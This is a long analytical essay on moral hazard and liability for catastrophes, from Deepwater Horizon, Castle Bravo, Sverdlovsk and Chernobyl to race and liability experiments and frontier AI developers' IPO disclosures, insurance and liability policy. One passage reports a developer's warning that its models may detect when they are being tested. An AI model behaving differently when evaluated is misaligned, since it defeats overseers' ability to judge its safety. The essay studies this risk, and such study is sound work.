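BP had long tracked and rewarded the prevention of injuries such as slips and sprains, which had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but it gave too little attention to the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. In 2005, a blast at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP had sought budget cuts of 25% there in 1999 and again in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. A former BP engineer told the commission that the company never asked anyone to cut corners, but that its drive to reduce costs often had that effect.

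This fits Holmström's point about tasks that are hard to measure, and suggests moral hazard between BP's owners and the people who ran its operations. It is less clear how far up the company the blame should go. The Harvard Business Review's *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball* criticises the commission for hardly examining the role of BP's board and senior managers.

One comparison suggests that regulation mattered too. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The figures cover deaths at work rather than major spills, and conditions at sea differ, so they don't prove that European rules would have prevented the blowout. But they make it hard to blame all of the danger on the nature of the industry or of particular companies.

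### Would a smaller company have paid?

A smaller company than BP would probably have gone bankrupt, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling thought it might have done so long before paying for all the damage. The law required offshore operators to show only that they could pay $35 million to $150 million, depending on the worst spill they might cause. A company with $5 billion in assets would easily have met that requirement but could have paid only about 8% of BP's bill.

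A company that had already lost everything would also have had less reason to limit the damage once the oil was flowing. BP saved money with each day it cut from the spill, but this company would have saved nothing by stopping the oil a week sooner. Its managers would have had a reason to hurry only if they feared prison or cared about the Gulf.

The government could press BP hard because BP was one of the largest producers in the Gulf and needed the government's goodwill to go on drilling there. The waiver and the compensation fund are therefore poor evidence of what a company with no future to protect would do.

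A public fund would have covered some of the rest. It could pay up to $1 billion per spill towards certain damages, and was financed by a tax of 8 cents on each barrel of oil. Like Michigan's old fund for fuel tanks, it charged careful and careless companies the same rate, and the commission pointed out that it gave drillers no incentive to reduce their risks.

Congress considered raising the liability cap to as much as $10 billion, or abolishing it, but small producers objected that they could not afford the insurance. The commission suggested a mutual pool in which premiums would depend on each company's risk. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of 2010, and the cap has since risen only with inflation. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) raised it to $167.8 million, less than 0.3% of what the spill cost BP. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, that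 was the most the bureau could do without a new law.

The Interior Department also made oil companies adopt formal safety management systems, which the industry's main trade association had resisted for years. Four large oil companies committed $1 billion to build equipment that could contain another deep-water blowout. The commission worried that interest would fade, as it had after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989, when the industry promised to fund research into cleaning up oil and soon forgot about it.

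### When the controller is a state

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. Foreign courts usually apply it to another state's official acts. Many states have given up part of this protection, but they tend to keep it for policy decisions.

In 1984, a federal judge awarded damages in ten cancer cases among people who had lived downwind of American nuclear tests in Nevada. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because the law that allows lawsuits against the US government excludes claims over policy judgments, which the court held included the planning of the tests. Congress chose to set up a compensation scheme three years later, but this was long after the tests, so the prospect of paying could hardly have influenced the officials who ran them.

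States can pass their immunity on to private firms. The US Department of Energy employs contractors to run nuclear sites, including weapons laboratories, and covers their entire liability to the public, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The Department of Energy (2023) argues that this supports safety, protects the public and has no adequate alternative. The department has an interest in defending the arrangement because it needs the contractors. But it does not rely on their fear of paying damages, because it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges if they break the rules knowingly and wilfully.

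Secrecy can weaken the remaining pressures on a state. Citizens can't vote against a programme they don't know about, and doctors can't treat people properly without knowing what has made them ill. Leaders may also live far from the danger, or have better information and shelter than everyone else.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached more than 200 islanders on nearby atolls and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

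American military and scientific officials decided to go ahead. The Marshallese had no vote in the United States, which governed the islands under a UN trusteeship. The US government paid Japan $2 million in 1955 without admitting liability. A 1986 settlement provided a US fund of $150 million for the Marshall Islands and ended the islanders' claims in American courts. A tribunal created under the settlement later awarded more than $2 billion, but ran out of money after paying a small part of it.

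The size of the explosion resulted from a scientific mistake. The officials had endangered even their own people. The firing crew had to shelter in a bunker at Bikini from the fallout, which also contaminated some of the task force's ships.

Ignorance does not explain everything. The commanders went ahead even though forecasts showed the winds becoming less favourable. The US Navy had moved the people of Rongelap Atoll before much smaller tests in 1946, but nobody moved them before the 1954 test. Evacuation would have taken government money and time, while the islanders bore most of the risk of staying. The pressure of a race with the Soviet Union, which had tested its own thermonuclear device the previous August, may also have mattered.

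Afterwards, the United States greatly enlarged the danger zone for the remaining tests in the series. The fallout also strengthened the international campaign against testing, which led to a 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues visited the city in the 1990s and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

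Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, blamed the release on a missing filter. He said workers had removed it because it was clogged and nobody recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without one. He was not there, and the full records have never been made public.

Moral hazard explains more about where the laboratory was and what happened after the release. Soviet leaders had chosen to make a biological weapon, in breach of a treaty they had signed in 1972, and to make it in a city of more than a million people. They could not warn residents without exposing the programme. Local doctors had to work out for themselves that they were dealing with anthrax, which antibiotics can often cure if treatment starts early. The secret police then took away hospital records. The secrecy protected the leaders, and some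 victims may have died because of it.

The families received no compensation at the time. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and was now president of Russia, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak and approved pensions for the families. The accident had meanwhile led the Soviet Union to move its production of anthrax weapons to a more remote site in Kazakhstan, where a leak would put fewer people at risk, but the programme continued in secret.

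### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test of its emergency power supply. The operators had let the reactor become unstable and had switched off some of its safety systems. Because of a design flaw, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power under certain conditions. Some Soviet specialists had known about this since at least 1983, but nobody had properly explained the flaw to the operators.

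The Soviet government at first blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, and in 1987 a court sent the plant's director and two senior engineers to labour camps. A 1992 report by international experts put much more weight on the reactor's design. One of the engineers had personally supervised the test that led to the accident and received a nearly fatal dose of radiation. His own life was at stake, but that could not make him cautious about a danger he did not understand.

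The specialists and officials who failed to pass on the warning are a better example of moral hazard. They did not work in the control room, and correcting the flaw would have required expensive changes and an admission that the design was bad. Secrecy made it easier to put off both. But they may have thought the dangerous conditions would never arise, and Soviet central planning rewarded people for meeting production targets whether or not anyone expected outsiders to bear the loss.

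The delay after the explosion is easier to attribute to secrecy. The authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating the neighbouring town of Pripyat, and told the world only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. A few days later, the May Day parade went ahead in Kiev.

People in the Soviet Union and its successor states paid most of the cost of the Chernobyl accident. Belarus, which received much of the fallout, has put its losses over thirty years at $235 billion. The Soviet Union paid no compensation abroad. British taxpayers, for example, compensated sheep farmers in Wales and northern England, where some restrictions on sheep lasted until 2012. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the main treaties on nuclear liability, and no foreign government brought a formal claim against it.

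After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type. Within five months, governments agreed on a treaty requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. In 1989, nuclear operators from East and West set up a world association, modelled on the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to review one another's plants. None of this made a state pay for damage abroad, although later agreements have expanded the treaties on nuclear liability.

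### The satellite that fell on Canada

The Soviet Union once paid Canada for damage caused by a satellite. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, which carried a small nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Soviet officials had decided to fly reactors in low orbits, where they powered radar for tracking ships. The system that was meant to lift the reactor into a higher orbit at the end of the mission failed.

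Canada and the Soviet Union had both joined a 1972 treaty that makes a state liable for any damage its space objects do on the ground, whether or not it was careless. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and cleanup and claimed C$6 million of it. In 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting that the treaty obliged it to, which left Canadian taxpayers with nearly four-fifths of the cost.

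The case suggests that a treaty can help even when no court can force a state to pay. Canada did not have to prove carelessness, which would have been nearly impossible with a secret military satellite. The debris also left no doubt about who was responsible. After Chernobyl, by contrast, governments seeking compensation would first have had to argue about whether the Soviet Union owed them anything.

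The Soviet Union stopped launching these satellites for about two years and redesigned them so that the reactor core would separate and burn up more completely. It then resumed launches, and another satellite fell in 1983. The C$3 million payment probably had little influence on either decision. The sum was trivial for a superpower, and paying it improved relations with Canada, so the settlement is weak evidence about whether a state would pay a claim for billions.

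## What people and language models do in race and liability experiments

Researchers can have volunteers play a simple game, change one rule and see whether they take more risk. They can't do this with a real disaster, for example by rerunning the Deepwater Horizon spill with a different liability cap. Most of these experiments include either a race or a way of shifting losses onto other people, and hardly any include both.

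### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who are level split the prize.

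Each round also pays the player a few points:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe pays more whatever the rival does, but the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tie face the same risk, but a player who comes second does not.

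In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn 68 before any setback, or an average of 61 if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. In the two riskier groups, both players would do much better by staying safe. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize and earn 99 points on average, even with a 90% maximum risk.

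Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum. They also expected a player's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their willingness to gamble made no clear difference.

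After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between the groups is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant after adjusting for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

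Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. The table gives the main results from their fullest analysis. A positive coefficient means that players were more likely to choose Unsafe, and the p-value is the chance of finding an association at least this strong if none existed.

| What had happened so far | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
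| The rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| The player was one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Extra effect of each step ahead if the player had just chosen Unsafe | 0.466 | 0.011 |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | below 0.1 |

When a player was roughly level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 83% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe than if the rival had chosen Safe. When both had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 34% higher for each step the player was behind.

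The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being behind was associated with more Unsafe choices only among players who had just chosen Safe. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that ignores how race position and previous choice combine, position had no clear effect.

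The rival's last move is a better predictor. In the simpler analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival more than doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply. The estimate is smaller (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057) in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had originally planned, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more often throughout. Some of what looks like copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. The researchers warn that none of these associations shows that one player's move caused the other's.

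The rules also gave trailing players an extra reason to gamble, because a player who made Unsafe moves and then lost could not suffer a setback. Only a winner could. A real developer in second place lacks this protection, because its model could cause an accident no matter who is ahead.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33% of Claude Opus 5's and 54% of GPT-5.4-nano's. Three Gemini Flash models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. People in the original experiment chose it 56% of the time over the same rounds.

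GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but it played differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict people's choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of its predictive weight, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. People's play was also more varied. A search for common patterns of play found eleven. All eleven occurred among people, whereas every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns.

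The language models also differed in how they responded to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10% and 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 went from nearly always choosing Unsafe to almost never choosing it. GPT-5-nano hardly changed. In a theoretical benchmark for the game, Unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, but people did not show this drop at all.

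Instructions to models had a much larger effect than any attitude measured in people. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a developer let AI agents decide how much testing to do, a small change in the wording of their instructions could therefore make them much more or less cautious.

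It is unclear how well the models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test only to an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of questions about the current state of a race and 17% of questions that required calculating an expected payoff.

The experiment also included races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, although one might expect it to from Gan's model, where more developers mean a faster race. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison is a poor test of that prediction.

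### The risk in these races is private

A player who chooses Unsafe in this game risks only their own earnings. If the winner has a setback, neither the rival nor anyone outside the game is harmed. The experiments therefore test racing, but not moral hazard or shared hazard. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the risk is private and suggest adding liability in later experiments.

The human results are still indirect evidence about moral hazard. Players who could lose their own money behaved much the same whether the maximum chance of losing it was 60% or 90%. If AI developers are like them, making developers bear more of their own losses might change their behavior little while they are still racing. But the players may have behaved this way because they hadn't worked out the odds, which depended on how often they chose Unsafe and on whether they won.

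### When someone else bears the loss

*Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to moral hazard. A large and varied sample of people made risky choices on behalf of others. Those whose contracts rewarded them for taking more risk responded strongly to the incentive, without much apparent concern for the people whose money they were risking.

In the 2013 version of the study, Andersson and colleagues describe two kinds of incentive, a hedged contract that shielded the decision-maker from the risk and a tournament that rewarded doing better than rivals. Under both, decision-makers exposed other people to more risk than in a baseline without such incentives. The tournament is a rare case of people competing with someone else's money.

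More altruistic people increased the risk by less, but Andersson and colleagues conclude that a lack of concern about other people's risk can flourish without "financial psychopaths." This matters for any plan that relies on appointing decent people to run AI companies because, although decency seems to help, ordinary people still responded to the contracts.

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of liability rules*, tested what happens when the person who causes an accident may have to pay for it. According to the 2013 working paper, German students took the role of a firm with 40 points, worth about €6.70. Each of five rounds carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out everything another student had. The firm could pay 1 point to cut that chance to 1%, and nobody else could see whether it had paid.

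With no liability, students paid for the precaution in 50% of rounds on average. A selfish student would never have paid, so conscience had more effect than predicted. Students paid in 66% of rounds under strict liability and 70% under a negligence rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In theory, everyone should have paid under either rule, so liability had less effect than predicted.

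Liability seems to have mattered most for students who rated themselves as more selfish. Without it, they paid less often than the others, but under liability there was no clear difference. The students didn't know whether they would end up as the firm or the victim, which may have made them more considerate than a real firm would be.

In half of the sessions the victim had 30 points, which the firm could always repay, and in the other half 50, which it could not. Students took about as much care in both cases. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shavell's theory that firms take less care when they can't pay for all the damage. A precaution that costs 1 point and cuts the chance of an accident by four percentage points is worth buying for anyone with at least 25 points to lose, and the students always had at least 35. The larger accident also put more of their own money at risk, up to 40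 points instead of 30.

To test the theory, the experiment would have needed firms with, for example, 15 points, which the theory predicts would take no care under either rule. Its results therefore do not rule out a serious judgment-proof problem among firms that have much less to lose.

Conscience may also respond to the size of the harm. In the second half of the experiment, students with no liability paid more often when the victim had 50 points than when the victim had 30. The difference was not clear in the first half, so the result could be due to chance.

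*Laws and Norms* describes another experiment in which people could gain by risking losses to strangers. For some of them, enforcement was too weak to deter a purely selfish person. Liability rules made people more considerate overall, and strict liability seemed to have a greater effect than negligence. The law may work partly by showing people what others expect of them. If so, a liability rule could do some good even when a firm can't pay full damages.

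### When everyone loses together

Experiments on climate change have studied disasters that strike a whole group. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40. Over ten rounds, members could pay into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they would all lose their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%.

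When the probability was 90%, five out of ten groups reached the target. Only one in ten did so at 50%, and none did at 10%. If everyone had paid a fair share of €20, each person would have kept €20, whereas members of a group that paid nothing would have kept an average of €4 each at 90%. So a large and well-understood danger encouraged cooperation, but half of the groups still failed when success would have made every member much better off.

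The players in that experiment knew exactly how much they needed to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared a known target with an uncertain one. Groups of ten could make non-binding proposals and pledges before they contributed. When the target was 150 units, most groups averted the disaster. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributions collapsed and disaster became almost certain. Uncertainty about how much players would lose in a disaster made little difference.

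A known target gives each player a strong reason to contribute, because if everyone else does their part, one person holding back can cause the disaster. With the uncertain target, one extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, and nine-tenths of the benefit goes to other people. Players are then tempted to contribute slightly less, and once a few do, the others have less reason to keep contributing.

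This is discouraging for voluntary pacing in AI, where the danger point is also uncertain. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed only once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing can watch each other and respond. A group that could see a broken pledge and react to it might do better.

### Role-plays with companies and governments

Role-plays allow much richer decisions than these games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2025) analyses 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as leaders of AI companies and governments. Facilitators who had run the sessions over four years identified recurring patterns.

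In the simulated games, races tended to destabilise the world, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Companies' interests also clashed with those of their governments. Cybersecurity was important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These sessions are useful for finding problems that a simple model leaves out, such as what a government does when a company undermines its treaty. They are weak evidence about how often such problems would occur, because there was no comparison group without a race and the patterns come from the facilitators' own experience. The game's designers also had to decide in advance how dangerous AI would be and what would make it safer, so the outcomes partly reflect their views.

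### Small stakes and invented disasters

The precaution in the liability experiment cost a student about 17 cents. Many people will pay that to protect a stranger, but they might not delay a product for a month at a cost of billions. Small stakes could also bias results in the other direction, because people may gamble more freely with a £2 prize than with their savings. Experiments like these are better at showing whether a rule changes behaviour than by how much.

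Most of the players were students or online volunteers who decided alone. The leaders of AI companies have lawyers, boards and investors, and they chose to work on a technology that others avoid because they think it too dangerous. Experiments with random volunteers can't reproduce that selection. Andersson and colleagues did use a varied sample, which makes it less likely that only students respond to risky contracts this way.

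The researchers also told players the odds, or at least the range of possibilities. AI developers have to judge the danger themselves, and those who stand to gain from a release may find it easier to believe it is safe. These experiments can't measure such wishful thinking, or show how people behave when the disaster might kill them.

### The missing experiment

No experiment in the table combines a race with a loss to strangers that the player might have to pay for.

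| Experiment | Is there a prize for beating a rival? | Who loses in a disaster or failed gamble? | Can the person responsible have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Yes | The player who took the risk | No |
| Andersson and colleagues | For some players | Other people | No |
| Angelova and colleagues | No | A stranger | In some sessions |
| Milinski and colleagues | No | The whole group | No |
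| Barrett and Dannenberg | No | The whole group | No |

*Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2021) studies two firms that jointly cause environmental harm and share liability for it. This setup would be a good starting point for studying AI accidents with more than one cause, but the firms do not race each other.

The missing experiment would separately vary whether players race and who bears the loss. Half of the players would compete for a prize, and the other half would work alone, with the same reward for speed but nobody to beat. Within each half, an accident would wipe out the player's own earnings in one group and a stranger's in another. In a third group, the stranger would lose the money and the player would have to repay as much of it as they could. The chance of an accident and the amount lost would be the same throughout, and players who came second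 could also cause accidents.

Players working alone would show moral hazard if they chose Unsafe more often when a stranger bore the loss than when they bore it themselves. The race would have an effect if having a rival led players who risked only their own money to choose Unsafe more often. The experiment could also show whether a race makes people more willing to endanger strangers than themselves. A seventh group, in which an accident wiped out both rivals' earnings, would test how players respond to a shared hazard.

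In some sessions, the stranger's loss would need to be much larger than the player's earnings, so that the player could pay only a small part of it. In others, the player could pay a premium before each Unsafe move that covers the whole expected loss. Comparing the two kinds of session would show whether charging in advance still works when the player could never pay the full bill afterwards.

Fernández Domingos and Han paid each player at most £7. At that rate, seven groups of 200 players would cost no more than £9,800, plus whatever the strangers received.

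## What the record of frontier AI developers shows

The available evidence is what frontier AI developers have told investors, asked of governments and done after accidents, because nobody can randomly assign some developers to bear more of the loss from a disaster. Most of this evidence fits more than one explanation.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It made the statement public in late October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. They closed 17% above the offer price that day, valuing the company at about $1.3 trillion based on outstanding shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

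Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. It also told investors that it might be unable to insure some AI-related liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. National Law Review quotes the company as saying this could leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses".

These warnings show that Anthropic's leaders know a disaster could cost more than insurers would pay, but not that they expect to escape the loss. Lawyers write such warnings for shareholders, who care about what the company might have to pay rather than what victims might fail to collect. In Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, says that disclosing the risks also limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Disclosure does not give the same protection against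 claims over a harmful product.

Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic had for sale, according to Bloomberg Law. They may have done so because they can lose only what they invest, or because they thought the danger was remote or the warnings were routine. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Lenders therefore have no reason to charge Anthropic more for running that risk.

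Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Even a stake that large may not make them cautious. Suppose again that a release would earn the company $20 billion but have a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The founders' share of the profit would be $2 billion. If the disaster wiped out their stake, their expected loss would be $1.5 billion, so they would go ahead if they considered only their own wealth.

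Anthropic also warned that its models may be able to tell when it is testing them, which limits its ability to judge whether they are safe (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). In Holmström's model, the agent knows how careful it has been, but a developer with misleading tests might believe a dangerous model was safe. An insurer or court that relied on the same tests would make the same mistake.

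In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Gan's model assumes that developers at full speed devote about 9%. The comparison is rough, because one week may not be typical and the two figures may be based on different definitions of safety work. Nobody knows what share would be enough. A low share could reflect moral hazard, a race between developers, or doubt that more safety research would help. Anthropic told investors that its returns on safety research were uncertain.

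### Bills that fall due whatever happens

Anthropic's commitments to suppliers affect how much victims could collect after a disaster and how much it would cost the company to slow down.

In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that, according to an earlier draft of the filing, about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic planned to spend on computing either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not it used the capacity. For example, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Of the $895.4 billion in commitments Anthropic reported in November, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal.

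The listing gave Anthropic more money to pay with. The company expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and it raised another $26 billion privately. With the cash and short-term investments it held in September, that makes about $237 billion.

Victims might have to share this money with suppliers. Suppose that Anthropic went bankrupt after a disaster, with victims claiming $1 trillion and suppliers $500 billion, and that every creditor received the same fraction of its claim. Victims would recover $158 billion, or about 16 cents on the dollar. These claims are hypothetical, and the real outcome would depend on which creditors had legal priority.

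The commitments also put pressure on Anthropic to keep growing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that five of its largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, which would have to grow by half to match that. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its sales, so a long delay could threaten that growth. This pressure would exist even if Anthropic had no rivals and paid in full for its accidents.

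It could become moral hazard if the company got into financial trouble. Jensen and Meckling showed that shareholders in a failing firm can gain from a gamble that lowers the firm's total value. A company worth over a trillion dollars is far from failing, but its value depends on expected growth, and its bills would not shrink if that growth stopped.

Suppliers have begun to guarantee some of the debt. In October, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial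 system. Protected lenders have less reason to watch how Anthropic behaves. Because of the guarantees, Anthropic's failure would also hurt more firms, which could strengthen the case for a government rescue.

### Insurance that nobody sells

The largest AI developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as they want. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that they are willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of liability cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, so covering a $1 trillion disaster would take 20,000 policies of that size.

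Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in saying there is a shortage. But Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage Marsh Risk, also sees too little insurance capacity for every kind of risk the AI boom creates, though he thinks this is changing.

The demand for insurance fits Shavell's theory. A firm has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay, but a claim for a few billion dollars would fall on a large developer's own shareholders. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly used without permission, and Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Anthropic's lawyers had warned the court of "potentially business-threatening" damages, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*.

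For losses of that size, a lack of insurance should make developers more careful, because they can't pass the cost to anyone else. But insurers often run simulations to see how likely an AI system is to make mistakes before they agree to cover it. A developer with no insurer avoids this scrutiny, including for dangers it could never pay for.

OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and funds to insure itself. A captive does not move the loss to anyone else, but it might still help victims if it kept some money out of reach of the firm's other creditors.

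Insurers have also begun to withdraw cover from ordinary businesses that use AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report in The Information that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions by mid-2026. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year, which large insurers such as AIG and Chubb can now use. Marsh told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

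Insurers' retreat from covering AI is far from complete. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers are "silent", meaning the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes them. A business with silent cover pays the same premium however carelessly it uses AI, much like a filling station in one of the old state funds. An exclusion would remove that moral hazard, but victims could then collect only what the business itself could pay.

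David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, has suggested a way to put executives' own money at risk. Staff can report safety problems internally under the White House accord, and Sacks thinks an insurer could sometimes use such a report to deny cover to the company's directors. That might make directors more careful, but it might also lead them to discourage staff from putting problems in writing, for the same reason that some tank owners had for hiding leaks.

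### What developers asked for and what Bessent refused

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability and that the government shouldn't give them one. He argued that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the point on CNBC on 21 September, accusing the labs of warning about extinction and then asking the government to relieve them of liability (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*).

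In an essay a few days before the hearing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had instead called for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". It would have let rival developers discuss safety without breaking competition law, but would still have left them liable for harm. Bessent may have had liability under competition law in mind, but he justified his refusal by arguing that developers must answer for what they build, which the waiver would not have changed.

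Bessent's description fits OpenAI better. FedScoop reports that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms involving AI. The Wall Street Journal reports that some unnamed industry officials want the government to provide a liability backstop. But there is no good evidence that the labs made limits on their liability a condition of slowing down.

A limit on liability matters most for losses that a developer could otherwise pay. If a law capped liability at $1 billion, a company with $237 billion would pay 1% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster instead of all of it. After a $10 trillion disaster, the company could pay only a small fraction of the cost even without the cap. A cap that applied only to developers that had taken specified precautions would work like a negligence rule and might lead to more care.

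Refusing an exemption does not make developers fully liable. Legal experts interviewed for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) said that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent acts on its own. The developer who trained the agent and the customer who gave it instructions can blame each other.

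This uncertainty weakens deterrence. The firm in the earlier worked example needed 600 at stake before it would take the precaution, but it would need 1,200 if it thought a court would make it pay only half the time. Bessent's policy also does not address companies that can't pay, and refusing an exemption today does not rule out a rescue later.

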